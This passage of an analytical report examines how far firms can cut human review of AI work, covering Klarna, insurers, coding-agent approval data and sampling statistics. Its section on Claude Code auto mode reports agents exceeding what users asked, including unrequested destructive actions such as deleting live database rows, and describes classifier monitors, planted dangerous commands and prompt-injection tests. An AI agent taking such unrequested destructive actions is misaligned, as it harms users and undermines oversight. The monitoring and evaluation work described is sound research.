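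Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known example of a reversal, though the reversal was smaller than people often suppose. Its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a note from the investment-research firm Sacra. That would leave more than a million handled by people. Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claim that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also laid off workers and paused hiring that year.

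In 2025 Klarna scaled back its plans to replace human agents. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that Forrester analyst Kate Leggett said the company had "overpivoted" on AI. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, proposed using people for a VIP service while AI answered the easy questions. But the company did not reduce its use of its AI assistant. On the third-quarter earnings call, Siemiatkowski said the assistant now did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

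The assistant's workload rose 22 percent in less than a year, from the equivalent of 700 full-time agents to 853. The value of goods sold through Klarna rose 32 percent in the year to the last quarter of 2025, so the assistant may have handled the same share of a larger number of conversations. A figure in full-time agents measures the volume of work, so it can rise even if the touchless rate does not.

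In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said that a growing share of Klarna's staff would be supporting customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*). There could still be fewer support staff than in 2022, because the company's total headcount had fallen 49 percent since then, according to Klarna (2026). If support staff went from 20 percent of 5,000 employees to 30 percent of 2,550, for example, their number would fall from 1,000 to 765.

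Salesforce, an American company that sells software for managing customers, replaced 4,000 of its customer-service jobs with AI agents in 2025, according to *Salesforce's AI Is Making Billions, But It's Also Cutting Jobs At Salesforce*, an opinionated article from the Indian news outlet Republic World. The article also reports that a round of layoffs in June 2026 was the company's third in nine months, although it affected technology, product and administrative jobs. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, has told investors that AI reduces the number of support staff the company needs.

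Salesforce also sells such agents, so its own staff cuts advertise them. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion, citing the "industry-leading resolution rates" of Fin's agent, which also drive Fin's income (Salesforce, 2026).

Salesforce publishes a count of "Agentic Work Units" for its own platform. It reported 15.2 billion units to date in its results for the quarter to 31 October 2026, 7.2 billion of them from that quarter (Salesforce, 2026). The total now includes Fin, so part of the growth came from buying Fin. Like Klarna's 853 agents, the count measures volume and can rise whether or not the agents solve customers' problems.

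None of these figures is an error rate, so they cannot show whether the cuts went too far. The Commonwealth Bank reversal is informative because the bank could check its forecast against the number of incoming calls, which it did not have to define or estimate. A company could do a similar check for chats by counting how many customers contact it again about the same problem, through any channel.

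### Claims and back offices

Insurers have published few results from agents, so most expectations come from companies that sell to them. IBM, which sells agent software and consulting, reports in *The next era of claims operations* that 77 percent of insurance executives expect transactional processes to run autonomously within two years. In the same research, 91 percent expected agents to deliver "real-time optimization" by 2027, and 83 percent stressed that human expertise remains indispensable.

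IBM doesn't say how many executives it surveyed or when. It also doesn't define a transactional process, which could mean anything from sending a payment to deciding a claim. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 60 percent of them expected autonomous transactions and also considered human expertise indispensable. The two views are compatible if people handle the exceptions, as in IBM's example of storm damage. Agents classify the claim from the homeowner's photos, check the policy, look for fraud and estimate the loss, and an adjuster handles whatever the agents can't.

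The 77 percent figure is a forecast by executives and doesn't show that the software will be reliable enough in two years. But a forecast can become a target once someone writes it into a budget, as in the hypothetical department that let its reviewers go before the new software arrived. IBM itself says that insurers get the best results by applying agents within clear constraints instead of pursuing broad efficiency goals, though it offers no data for this.

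*Agentic AI's Advantage for Health Insurers* (Storms, Burgdorf and colleagues, 2026) uses client work by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to estimate in more detail how much of each process agents could take over. BCG also has a commercial interest, since it advises insurers on adopting agents.

| Process | Share agents could do | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reimbursement | 60–80% | Checking refusals, complex or disputed claims |
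| Enrolment | 60–80% | Unclear cases, final confirmation |
| Benefits administration | 60–70% | Sample audits, oversight, policy updates |
| Fraud, waste and abuse | 40–70% | Confirming cases, challenging providers |
| Care approvals | 40–60% | Borderline medical judgements, appeals |

BCG's estimates are shares of the work in a process, which can differ greatly from touchless rates. If agents do 70 percent of the work on every claim and a person finishes each one, the touchless rate is zero, as it is for Allianz's spoiled-food claims. An executive who mistakes the estimates for touchless rates could set a target they don't support.

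Storms and colleagues also describe a large European insurer that cut the time to process a claim from 30–60 minutes to 2–4 minutes. Previously, about a third of claims arrived in formats that older software could not read, which caused a backlog of several weeks. People now handle unusual cases and check refusals. The insurer's "leakage", or unnecessary payouts, fell by 3 to 5 percent of its total payout.

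That last saving may be much larger than the saving in staff time. An insurer that pays out $1 billion a year would save $30 million to $50 million. BCG does not report how many claims the new system wrongly paid or wrongly refused, so some of the saving could come from refusing valid claims. Human review of refusals is the main safeguard against that, provided the reviewers examine the claims before signing off.

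BCG expects insurers to supervise agents either by having a specialist review every decision before it leaves the company, or by having specialists audit samples, monitor the system's performance and maintain its rules. It says the choice depends on local regulation and the insurer's appetite for risk, and gives a money limit on automatic payments as one example. Reviewing every decision may become harder to staff, since BCG expects many insurers to lose 30 to 50 percent of their experienced workforce to retirement over the next decade.

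Soroco's *How a Leading Insurer Increased Straight-Through Claim Processing by 32%*, an advertisement in the form of a case study, describes agents' struggles more openly. An unnamed insurer's AI claims agents did well in testing, but on real claims people had to step in on 41 percent of the decisions that Soroco's software observed, and the insurer could not tell why. Soroco found that 18 recurring combinations of claim type, customer and claim value accounted for over 60 percent of the repeated manual decisions. More than a third of the interventions depended on information outside the main systems, such as the claim history or notes.

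The insurer then turned many of these recurring decisions into instructions and tests for the agents. Soroco reports a 32 percent increase in straight-through processing and a 28 percent fall in manual effort, but does not give the starting rate. A rise from about 47 to 62 percent would fit both figures if each manual claim took as much work as before.

Soroco's method should make the agents right more often, but it treats the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, and the case study gives no error rate for the claims that were then processed without human review. Reviewers often overrode fraud warnings for providers they trusted. If agents learn to do the same, there may no longer be a reviewer to notice when a trusted provider starts submitting false bills.

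### Coding agents and the move from approving to watching

Software development has much better data. It accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic studied, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic can also follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but it sees only isolated actions by agents that its customers build.

When Anthropic studied Claude Code, the tool by default asked the user's permission for each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Full auto-approval is the strictest measure of a touchless rate, and Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 percent of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

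Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve actions one by one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a rise in auto-approval does not mean that people have stopped supervising.

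Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude also escalates to users by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

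The evidence that people watch agents is weaker than the evidence that they approve fewer individual actions. Even experienced users leave over 90 percent of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. An uninterrupted turn may mean that the user watched closely and saw nothing wrong, or that the user wasn't watching. The two curves also combine all sessions, so some of the extra interruptions may come from sessions in which people still approved each action.

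Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching errors. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14 percent were because the user had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step personally. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

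The comparison between new and experienced users is also weak because the experienced users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would mostly have left before reaching that many.

Anthropic found that, among its customers' own agents, people appeared to have some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. But if errors on complex tasks are more common or more expensive, the cost formula for thresholds would call for more human checks on them, which is the opposite of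 the pattern Anthropic found.

Anthropic uses the study to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action, a position that would benefit Anthropic because it sells agents. It also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because programmers can test code before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. For example, an insurance adjuster who watched an agent refuse a claim would have no quick way to test the decision.

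The auto-approval rate may also soon stop measuring users' trust, because Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an automated check would replace manual approval by default on most paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

### Human review under an output target

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

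The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Little of the increase came at the time of the announcement. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI tools and kept rising as they used them more. He and colleagues cautiously estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, excluding changes that affected everyone in the same month.

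They also tested whether developers had inflated the number. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers gamed the count, but they do not measure how useful the added code was.

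The company's review process changed much more than its code did.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the shares in the table apply to the same period, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. People reviewed more but could not keep up, and the median reviewer's extra work was almost all approvals without comment.

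Quality did not obviously fall when humans reviewed less. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality because the reviewers who decide what to merge were checking less. The other measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and the changes labelled as AI-written may tend to be safer ones.

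The company's speed figures could mislead a manager in the same way as a touchless rate. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours, and that figure then fell. But among pull requests that received a written human comment, the equivalent figure was around 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because the company had started sending more changes through AI review and automatic approval, not because human review had become faster.

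This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort moves towards the task that the employer measures. The target counted merged pull requests and did not reward careful review. However, He and colleagues studied one company and had no similar company that adopted AI without a target, so they cannot separate the target's effect on review from the effect of the volume of AI-written code. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which probably made its gains larger than most firms would see.

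Open-source projects offer a partial comparison because outside contributors have no manager setting them a target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use received a formal review from another person, and that share held steady throughout the study. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

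The paper calls one group "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Humans reviewed fewer than 30 percent of their pull requests, down from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use. Even then, their work received less review than other people's, and the rate fell further as AI use spread.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, also found that contributors closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without an explicit review. Jointly written pull requests from people who did not own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the usual pattern for human-written code. When people do review AI-written code, they may examine it more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8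 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

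## How much does human review catch?

A review protects people only if the reviewer finds the errors. The worked example assumed that reviewers catch every error, which made it worth paying $5 to check each case when the software is right 90 percent of the time. If reviewers miss most errors, the firm pays their wages, customers wait, and most mistakes still go out, now with a person's approval. This is the strongest argument for cutting review, and how strong it is depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch.

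### The break-even point when reviewers miss errors

Call that share k. Reviewing a case costs R plus the cost of any error the reviewer misses, so on average it costs R + (1 − p) × (1 − k) × E. Releasing the case still costs (1 − p) × E. Releasing is cheaper when

p > 1 − R/(k × E).

If reviewers miss half the errors, the threshold in the worked example falls from 95 percent to 1 − 5/50, or 90 percent. Releasing the 1,500 cases in the 90 percent group then costs the same as reviewing them. Releasing them lets through 150 errors, which cost $15,000. Reviewing them costs $7,500 in reviewers' time and lets through 75 errors, which cost another $7,500.

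The table gives the monthly total for all 10,000 cases at three catch rates.

| Touchless rate | All errors caught | Half caught | One in ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | $91,000 | $123,800 |
| 50% | $27,500 | $67,250 | $99,050 |
| 65% | $24,500 | $62,000 | $92,000 |
| 80% | $32,000 | $62,000 | $86,000 |
| 100% | $82,000 | $82,000 | $82,000 |

If reviewers catch half the errors, the 80 percent target costs no more than the old optimum of 65 percent. If they catch one in ten, the cheapest policy is to review nothing, even in the group where the software is wrong 30 percent of the time. At that catch rate, going from 65 to 100 percent touchless saves $10,000 a month, but raising the catch rate to 100 percent would save $67,500.

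Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose they catch half the errors in the 90 percent group but wrongly overturn 2 percent of the 1,350 right answers. They remove 75 errors and add 27, so the firm spends $7,500 on review to avoid a net $4,800 in errors.

### Auto mode against people clicking "approve"

Anthropic published its own figures on the catch rate when it announced the August switch to automated checks in Claude Code. In the new default setting, auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) checks the agent's riskier actions before they run, looking for any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic claimed that auto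 mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested.

The main test used 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0 percent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised auto mode's catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

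This test probably understates what a careful developer would catch. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, while a developer has good reason to stop a command that would wipe out a week's work. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, so a classifier built to block destructive actions should recognise them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports a harder test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee asked for. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Employees had refused some of the 52 at the time. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

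Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the safety system may flag the same behavior more readily in one mode than the other. Anthropic gives no session counts.

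The other measures did not involve human reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file are meant to take over the agent. It made 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without checks, such attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average against the latest Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

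The claim that auto mode is at least as safe as manual review therefore rests on the tester study and the flagged sessions. Anthropic sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode replaces a human check with an automated one, so its results do not support lowering a threshold to let work through unchecked.

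### What a high approval rate can and cannot show

Anthropic also found that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many click without reading. The rate alone is not enough to show that, because most requests may be safe. If 30 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves exactly 97 percent. If only 5 do, a reviewer with that approval rate is refusing at least 25 harmless requests. If 100 do, the same reviewer is approving at least 70 bad ones. Telling these cases apart requires planting known errors, as the vendor did, or rechecking the approved requests. An insurer whose claims handlers agree with the software 99 percent of the time has the same problem.

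Other figures from Anthropic suggest that inattention is more likely. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, so they can be critical when they have something worth reading, although some rejections are a matter of taste. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and for those users the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all.

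### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

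The pair beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI where the AI was better. One of the pooled studies tried the same set-up on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In identifying birds from photographs, the figures were 73, 81 and 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the software at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. On these figures, a company that paid people to check every suspected fake review would be four percentage points less accurate than if it used the AI alone.

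The same researchers then repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers up to late October 2026. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.35. Newer AI has not closed this gap, although comparing the pair with the better performer in each experiment probably exaggerates it a little, since some of the better performers were just lucky. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, and results differ so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

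In an August 2026 JAMA essay, four authors argued that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors correct it is likely to make care worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They blame doctors' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skills that people no longer practise. The essay relies on the 2024 meta-analysis, so it is not separate evidence for that finding, but it also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. The authors acknowledge that most of the supporting studies used simulated patients. Two of them also have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs a health-AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

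These findings are mainly evidence against reviewing every case. In over 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, usually on easy and hard cases alike. With an escalation threshold, people see only the doubtful cases. If a reviewer working alone would get 90 percent of those right and the software 70 percent, the task resembles the bird photographs more than the hotel reviews. The 2026 analysis also supports dividing the work, since pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of it, though that is a correlation across studies.

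### Looking for planted errors

In the most informative recent experiments, researchers plant errors and count how many of them people find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the work was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

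Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes). When the automatic checks failed visibly, people readily saw the problem. A visible failure also seemed to sharpen their attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, a firm could keep reviewers alert by mixing known errors into their queue, but it would have to do so often.

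Better displays have not yet solved the problem of reviewers missing errors. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking a log of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it hard to help human judges when they see the output of an AI system they know is usually right.

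The link between review time and errors caught suggests that a higher touchless rate could be useful even if it saves no money at first. Suppose the department releases the 90 percent group but keeps all its reviewers' hours, which a manager who has promised to cut wages can't do. Each of the remaining 2,000 cases then gets 75 percent more time. If reviewers previously caught half the errors, they will catch more overall once they find more than 62.5 percent of the errors in those cases.

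Choosing the right cases to review also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts that checking finished outputs misses errors. It argues that people should supervise an agent while it works, because its mistakes can be irreversible and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. The testers who approved almost every dangerous command were supervising agents in a similar way, so supervision during the run would need to be much better than repeated approval prompts.

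### "Symbolic reassurance"

The same doubts in medicine have produced the phrase "symbolic reassurance," which now appears in business articles. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, written for the health-technology company CureIS Healthcare, Knight describes insurers whose reviewers approve recommendations in batches. She credits a June 2026 piece in The Lancet with the observation that having a human in the loop (a person who reviews or approves what the AI does) is often symbolic reassurance.

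The original is a viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues in the issue of 6 June. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, reproduced its summary for an online health-information network. The viewpoint says that such oversight "functions more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". It is an argued essay, not an experiment, and does not estimate how many errors clinicians miss. It makes the familiar argument that clinicians lack the time and freedom to question software. It also argues that AI can spread existing inequalities to far more patients, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will not see harms that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. More time per case would not fix that, because such harms may only become visible across many patients.

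Abulibdeh and colleagues want clinicians to treat AI as one input to their deliberations, communities to be able to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that build and use the tools to bear the liability. They do not propose fewer reviewers, so an insurer that quoted the essay to justify cutting review would be leaving out its remedies.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026, The BMJ) makes a related argument using the example of a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it means writing a justification and taking the blame if the tool was right. The doctor has good reason to defer to the tool even when paying close attention.

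Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for review to protect patients: the reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Cigna's doctors, who averaged 1.2 seconds per refusal, did not have the time. If the account of naviHealth's 1 percent margin is right, its staff lacked the authority. In both cases, review failed partly because of decisions that management could reverse.

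### What the sum leaves out

The break-even formula counts only the errors that reviewers stop, but the firm also learns from their verdicts how often the software is right. It loses that evidence if it cuts review without auditing a sample. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a survey of 86 deployed agent systems found that 74 percent rely mainly on human evaluation.

Poor review distorts this evidence too. Reviewers who catch half the errors in the 90 percent group find 75 in 1,500 cases, so the software appears to be right 95 percent of the time. That is high enough for the original rule to end review of the whole group, even though the software is right only 90 percent of the time.

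The formula also omits accountability. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot where clinicians kept formal authorship of reports that AI had drafted. The AI was highly accurate, but professional responsibility still required the clinicians to verify everything, which the paper calls an "accountability paradox". Part of this problem comes from making one person responsible. A bank can answer for a wrong payment whether or not a clerk looked at it, and institutional liability of the kind that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose would let a hospital do the same for its errors. But the bank or hospital then has to bear the cost of the errors it releases, instead of leaving it with the customer or patient.

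People whose claims the software refuses also need a way to contest the decision. Knight observes that most insurers can produce a log entry showing that somebody looked at a claim, but far fewer can show the data and rules behind the decision at the time. A patient needs the facts and the reason for a refusal to dispute it, and a reviewer can record them. Patients can appeal automatic decisions too, so a person doesn't need to check every case beforehand for this purpose. Appeals need a record and staff with the knowledge and authority to change the result. A department that has let three of its seven reviewers go may no longer have enough of them to hear appeals.

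## How much evidence justifies a higher touchless rate?

Before a department stops reviewing a group of cases, it needs to know how often the software gets them wrong, which it can estimate by having people check a sample. The number of cases they must check depends mainly on how low an error rate the department wants to show, and it grows quickly as that rate falls.

### What a clean sample proves

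Suppose a clerk picks 59 cases at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If the software got 5 percent of such cases wrong, each case would have a 95 percent chance of being right, and the chance of finding no errors in all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. So either the error rate is below 5 percent, or the clerk drew an error-free sample that would turn up less than once in 20 tries. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent.

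For any error rate p, a sample of n cases contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rounded up, the answer is 59 cases for an error rate of 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. Factory inspectors use the same formula under the name "success run theorem", according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. With a weaker standard, 90 percent confidence that 90 percent of items are good, 22 clean items are enough.

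When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, n cases without an error show that the error rate is probably below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30, when many were reporting series of operations with no complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations has shown only that the risk is probably below 3 percent.

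For smaller samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact upper 95 percent confidence limit on the error rate after n cases with no errors, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten such cases the limit is 26 percent, so software that reads ten invoices perfectly in a sales demonstration could still get about one in four wrong.

If the sample contains a single error, it no longer supports the claim. The manual for reliability, a Python library for engineers, includes this warning about its own figure of 2,995. A department that expects a few errors can plan a larger sample from the start.

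| Errors found | To show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The larger samples matter because good software often fails a test that allows no errors. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, a sample of 299 cases contains no errors only 22 percent of the time, so a department using that test would usually reject the software even though its error rate is half the allowed limit.

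The department has to choose its row before it looks at any results. Otherwise, a manager with a deadline might draw one sample of 59 after another until one has no errors. If the true error rate is 5 percent, ten attempts give a 39 percent chance of at least one such sample.

The arithmetic also depends on the checkers finding every error. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 39 percent of the planted defects. If the department's checkers caught errors at that rate, it could conclude from 59 clean cases only that the true error rate is below about 13 percent. It would need 153 clean cases to conclude that the rate is below 5 percent.

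### Which cases to check

In the worked example, raising the touchless rate from 65 to 80 percent would add 1,500 cases, and the software gets 10 percent of those wrong, twice the break-even rate. A manager who wants the increase could still truthfully cite the 1.1 percent error rate among cases released so far. The increase would raise that rate to 2.75 percent, which would still pass if the company's limit is 5 percent.

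An audit of all released cases would probably miss this. If the department checked 400 of the 8,000 at random, about 75 would come from the new group, and the sample would typically contain 11 errors. That is few enough to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the overall error rate is below 5 percent. If the clerk instead checked 59 cases from the new group alone, about six would be wrong, and a sample with no errors would occur only once in 500 tries.

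More generally, the earlier record is a poor guide because a department that releases cases in order of confidence score starts with the easiest. If the scores are any good, each increase in the touchless rate adds harder cases than the one before, so five successful increases are weak evidence that a sixth will succeed.

The department may already have the evidence it needs, because people still review the next group. A month of ordinary work produces 1,500 reviewer decisions on that group at no extra cost, if someone records the software's first answer and whether the reviewer changed it. The department in the example would find about 150 errors if its reviewers caught them all, and could see that the target was a mistake before acting on it. A firm that gives an AI agent a new kind of work has no such records and has to run a pilot.

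Close calls need far more checking. Suppose an improved version gets 4 percent of the new group wrong, just low enough to make release worthwhile. The department would need about 2,700 verdicts, or every case in the group for nearly two months, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the error rate is below 5 percent. Release would save $1 a case, or $1,500 a month, so the department loses little by waiting.

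Software that does well on the new group overall may also fail on part of it, such as invoices from foreign suppliers. The department could divide the group into 20 types of supplier and require 59 clean cases from each, 1,180 in all. But if the software were wrong 5 percent of the time on every type, each type would have almost a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 63 percent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for this chance when the tests are independent, 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, where δ is the risk of a false pass in each test and N is the number of tests. As N grows, a false pass becomes almost certain.

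### Cho and Sun's procedure

A firm that tries many thresholds and picks the best one has the same problem. Cho and Sun designed their method for systems that give a case several attempts to pass a verifier. Each release rule in these systems sets a threshold and a limit on attempts. Because neither a stricter threshold nor fewer attempts guarantees a lower error rate, each rule needs its own test.

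1. The firm fixes its error limit, the risk it will accept of choosing a rule that breaks the limit, the rules it will consider, and the number of expert evaluations. Cho and Sun used a limit of 5 percent, a risk of 10 percent, and three thresholds with up to ten attempts each, which makes 30 rules.
2. The firm runs the system on pilot cases and gives each case one of the thresholds at random. The system stops at the first answer that reaches the threshold, or after the tenth attempt.
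3. An expert judges each answer that passed. A case with no passing answer needs no judgement, but it still counts when the firm estimates the automation rate.
4. For each rule, the firm works out how likely it would be to see so few errors if the rule's true error rate were exactly 5 percent. For a rule with no errors, this is the calculation behind the 59 cases. The general version is the exact binomial test.
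5. The firm corrects for having run 30 tests. It divides the 10 percent risk among the rules and starts with the one that has the strongest evidence for its share. Each time a rule passes, the remaining rules divide the risk between them. The firm stops at the first failure.
6. From the approved rules, the firm adopts the one with the highest estimated automation rate. If it has approved none, every case goes to a person.

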